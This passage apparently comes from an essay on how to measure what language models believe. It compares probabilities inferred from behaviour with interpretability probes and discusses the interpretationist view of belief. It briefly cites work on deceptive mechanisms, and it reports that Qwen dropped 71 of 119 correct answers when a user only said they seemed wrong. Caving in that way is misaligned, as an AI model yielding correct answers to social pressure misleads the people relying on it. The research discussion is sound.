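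For the most capable models, a number inferred from some responses ranked the rest correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions remained accurate for framings and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. In the best models, a single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other responses together, recovering over 90% of the predictive power above chance. For example, if chance is 50% and the full set of responses ranks 90% of cases correctly, a stated probability that recovers 90% of that power ranks 86% correctly. In weak models, the stated probability recovered much less.

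This is evidence of coherence and use in the answers, since the same number predicts both what the model states and what it decides. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one gave no detectable improvement, which counts against the model having several belief-like states in these tasks. The hidden states could still contain further information, because Smolin and Wilder used no probes. A useful next step would be to run truth probes on cases where the inferred number is confidently wrong. A probe that follows the number there would be reading the belief that guides the model's behaviour, whereas one that gives the right answer would have found information that the model's decisions don't reflect.

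This stems from a disagreement about what belief is. Smolin and Wilder take up the interpretationist view, on which a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. On that view, a probe that contradicts everything a model says and does isn't showing its beliefs, however accurate it is. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think behaviour offers too little evidence, since a language model can't collect the money from a bet. The success of the single number weakens that reason for capable models. Their requirement that the model use what the probe finds also fits the interpretationist view, because it ties belief to what the model does.

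The remaining explanation is that the model had no belief until someone asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)* raises this possibility about an experiment in which a model has to keep a secret concept in mind during a guessing game. Later readouts of the concept drifted, which the experimenters took as a change of belief. But the model may never have chosen a concept, in which case each readout showed only what it favoured at that moment. This explanation is more plausible for a concept the model is free to choose than for a fact it learned in training. Still, factual answers can be unstable too. In Tran's conversations, Qwen gave up 71 of its 119 correct answers when the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, without offering another.

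Reasoning can also produce a belief that wasn't there before. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had written, and the rest arose after the reasoning was complete. A probe that reads the hidden state before the reasoning starts can therefore disagree with the final answer even if both represent the model accurately, because the model's estimate may have changed in between.
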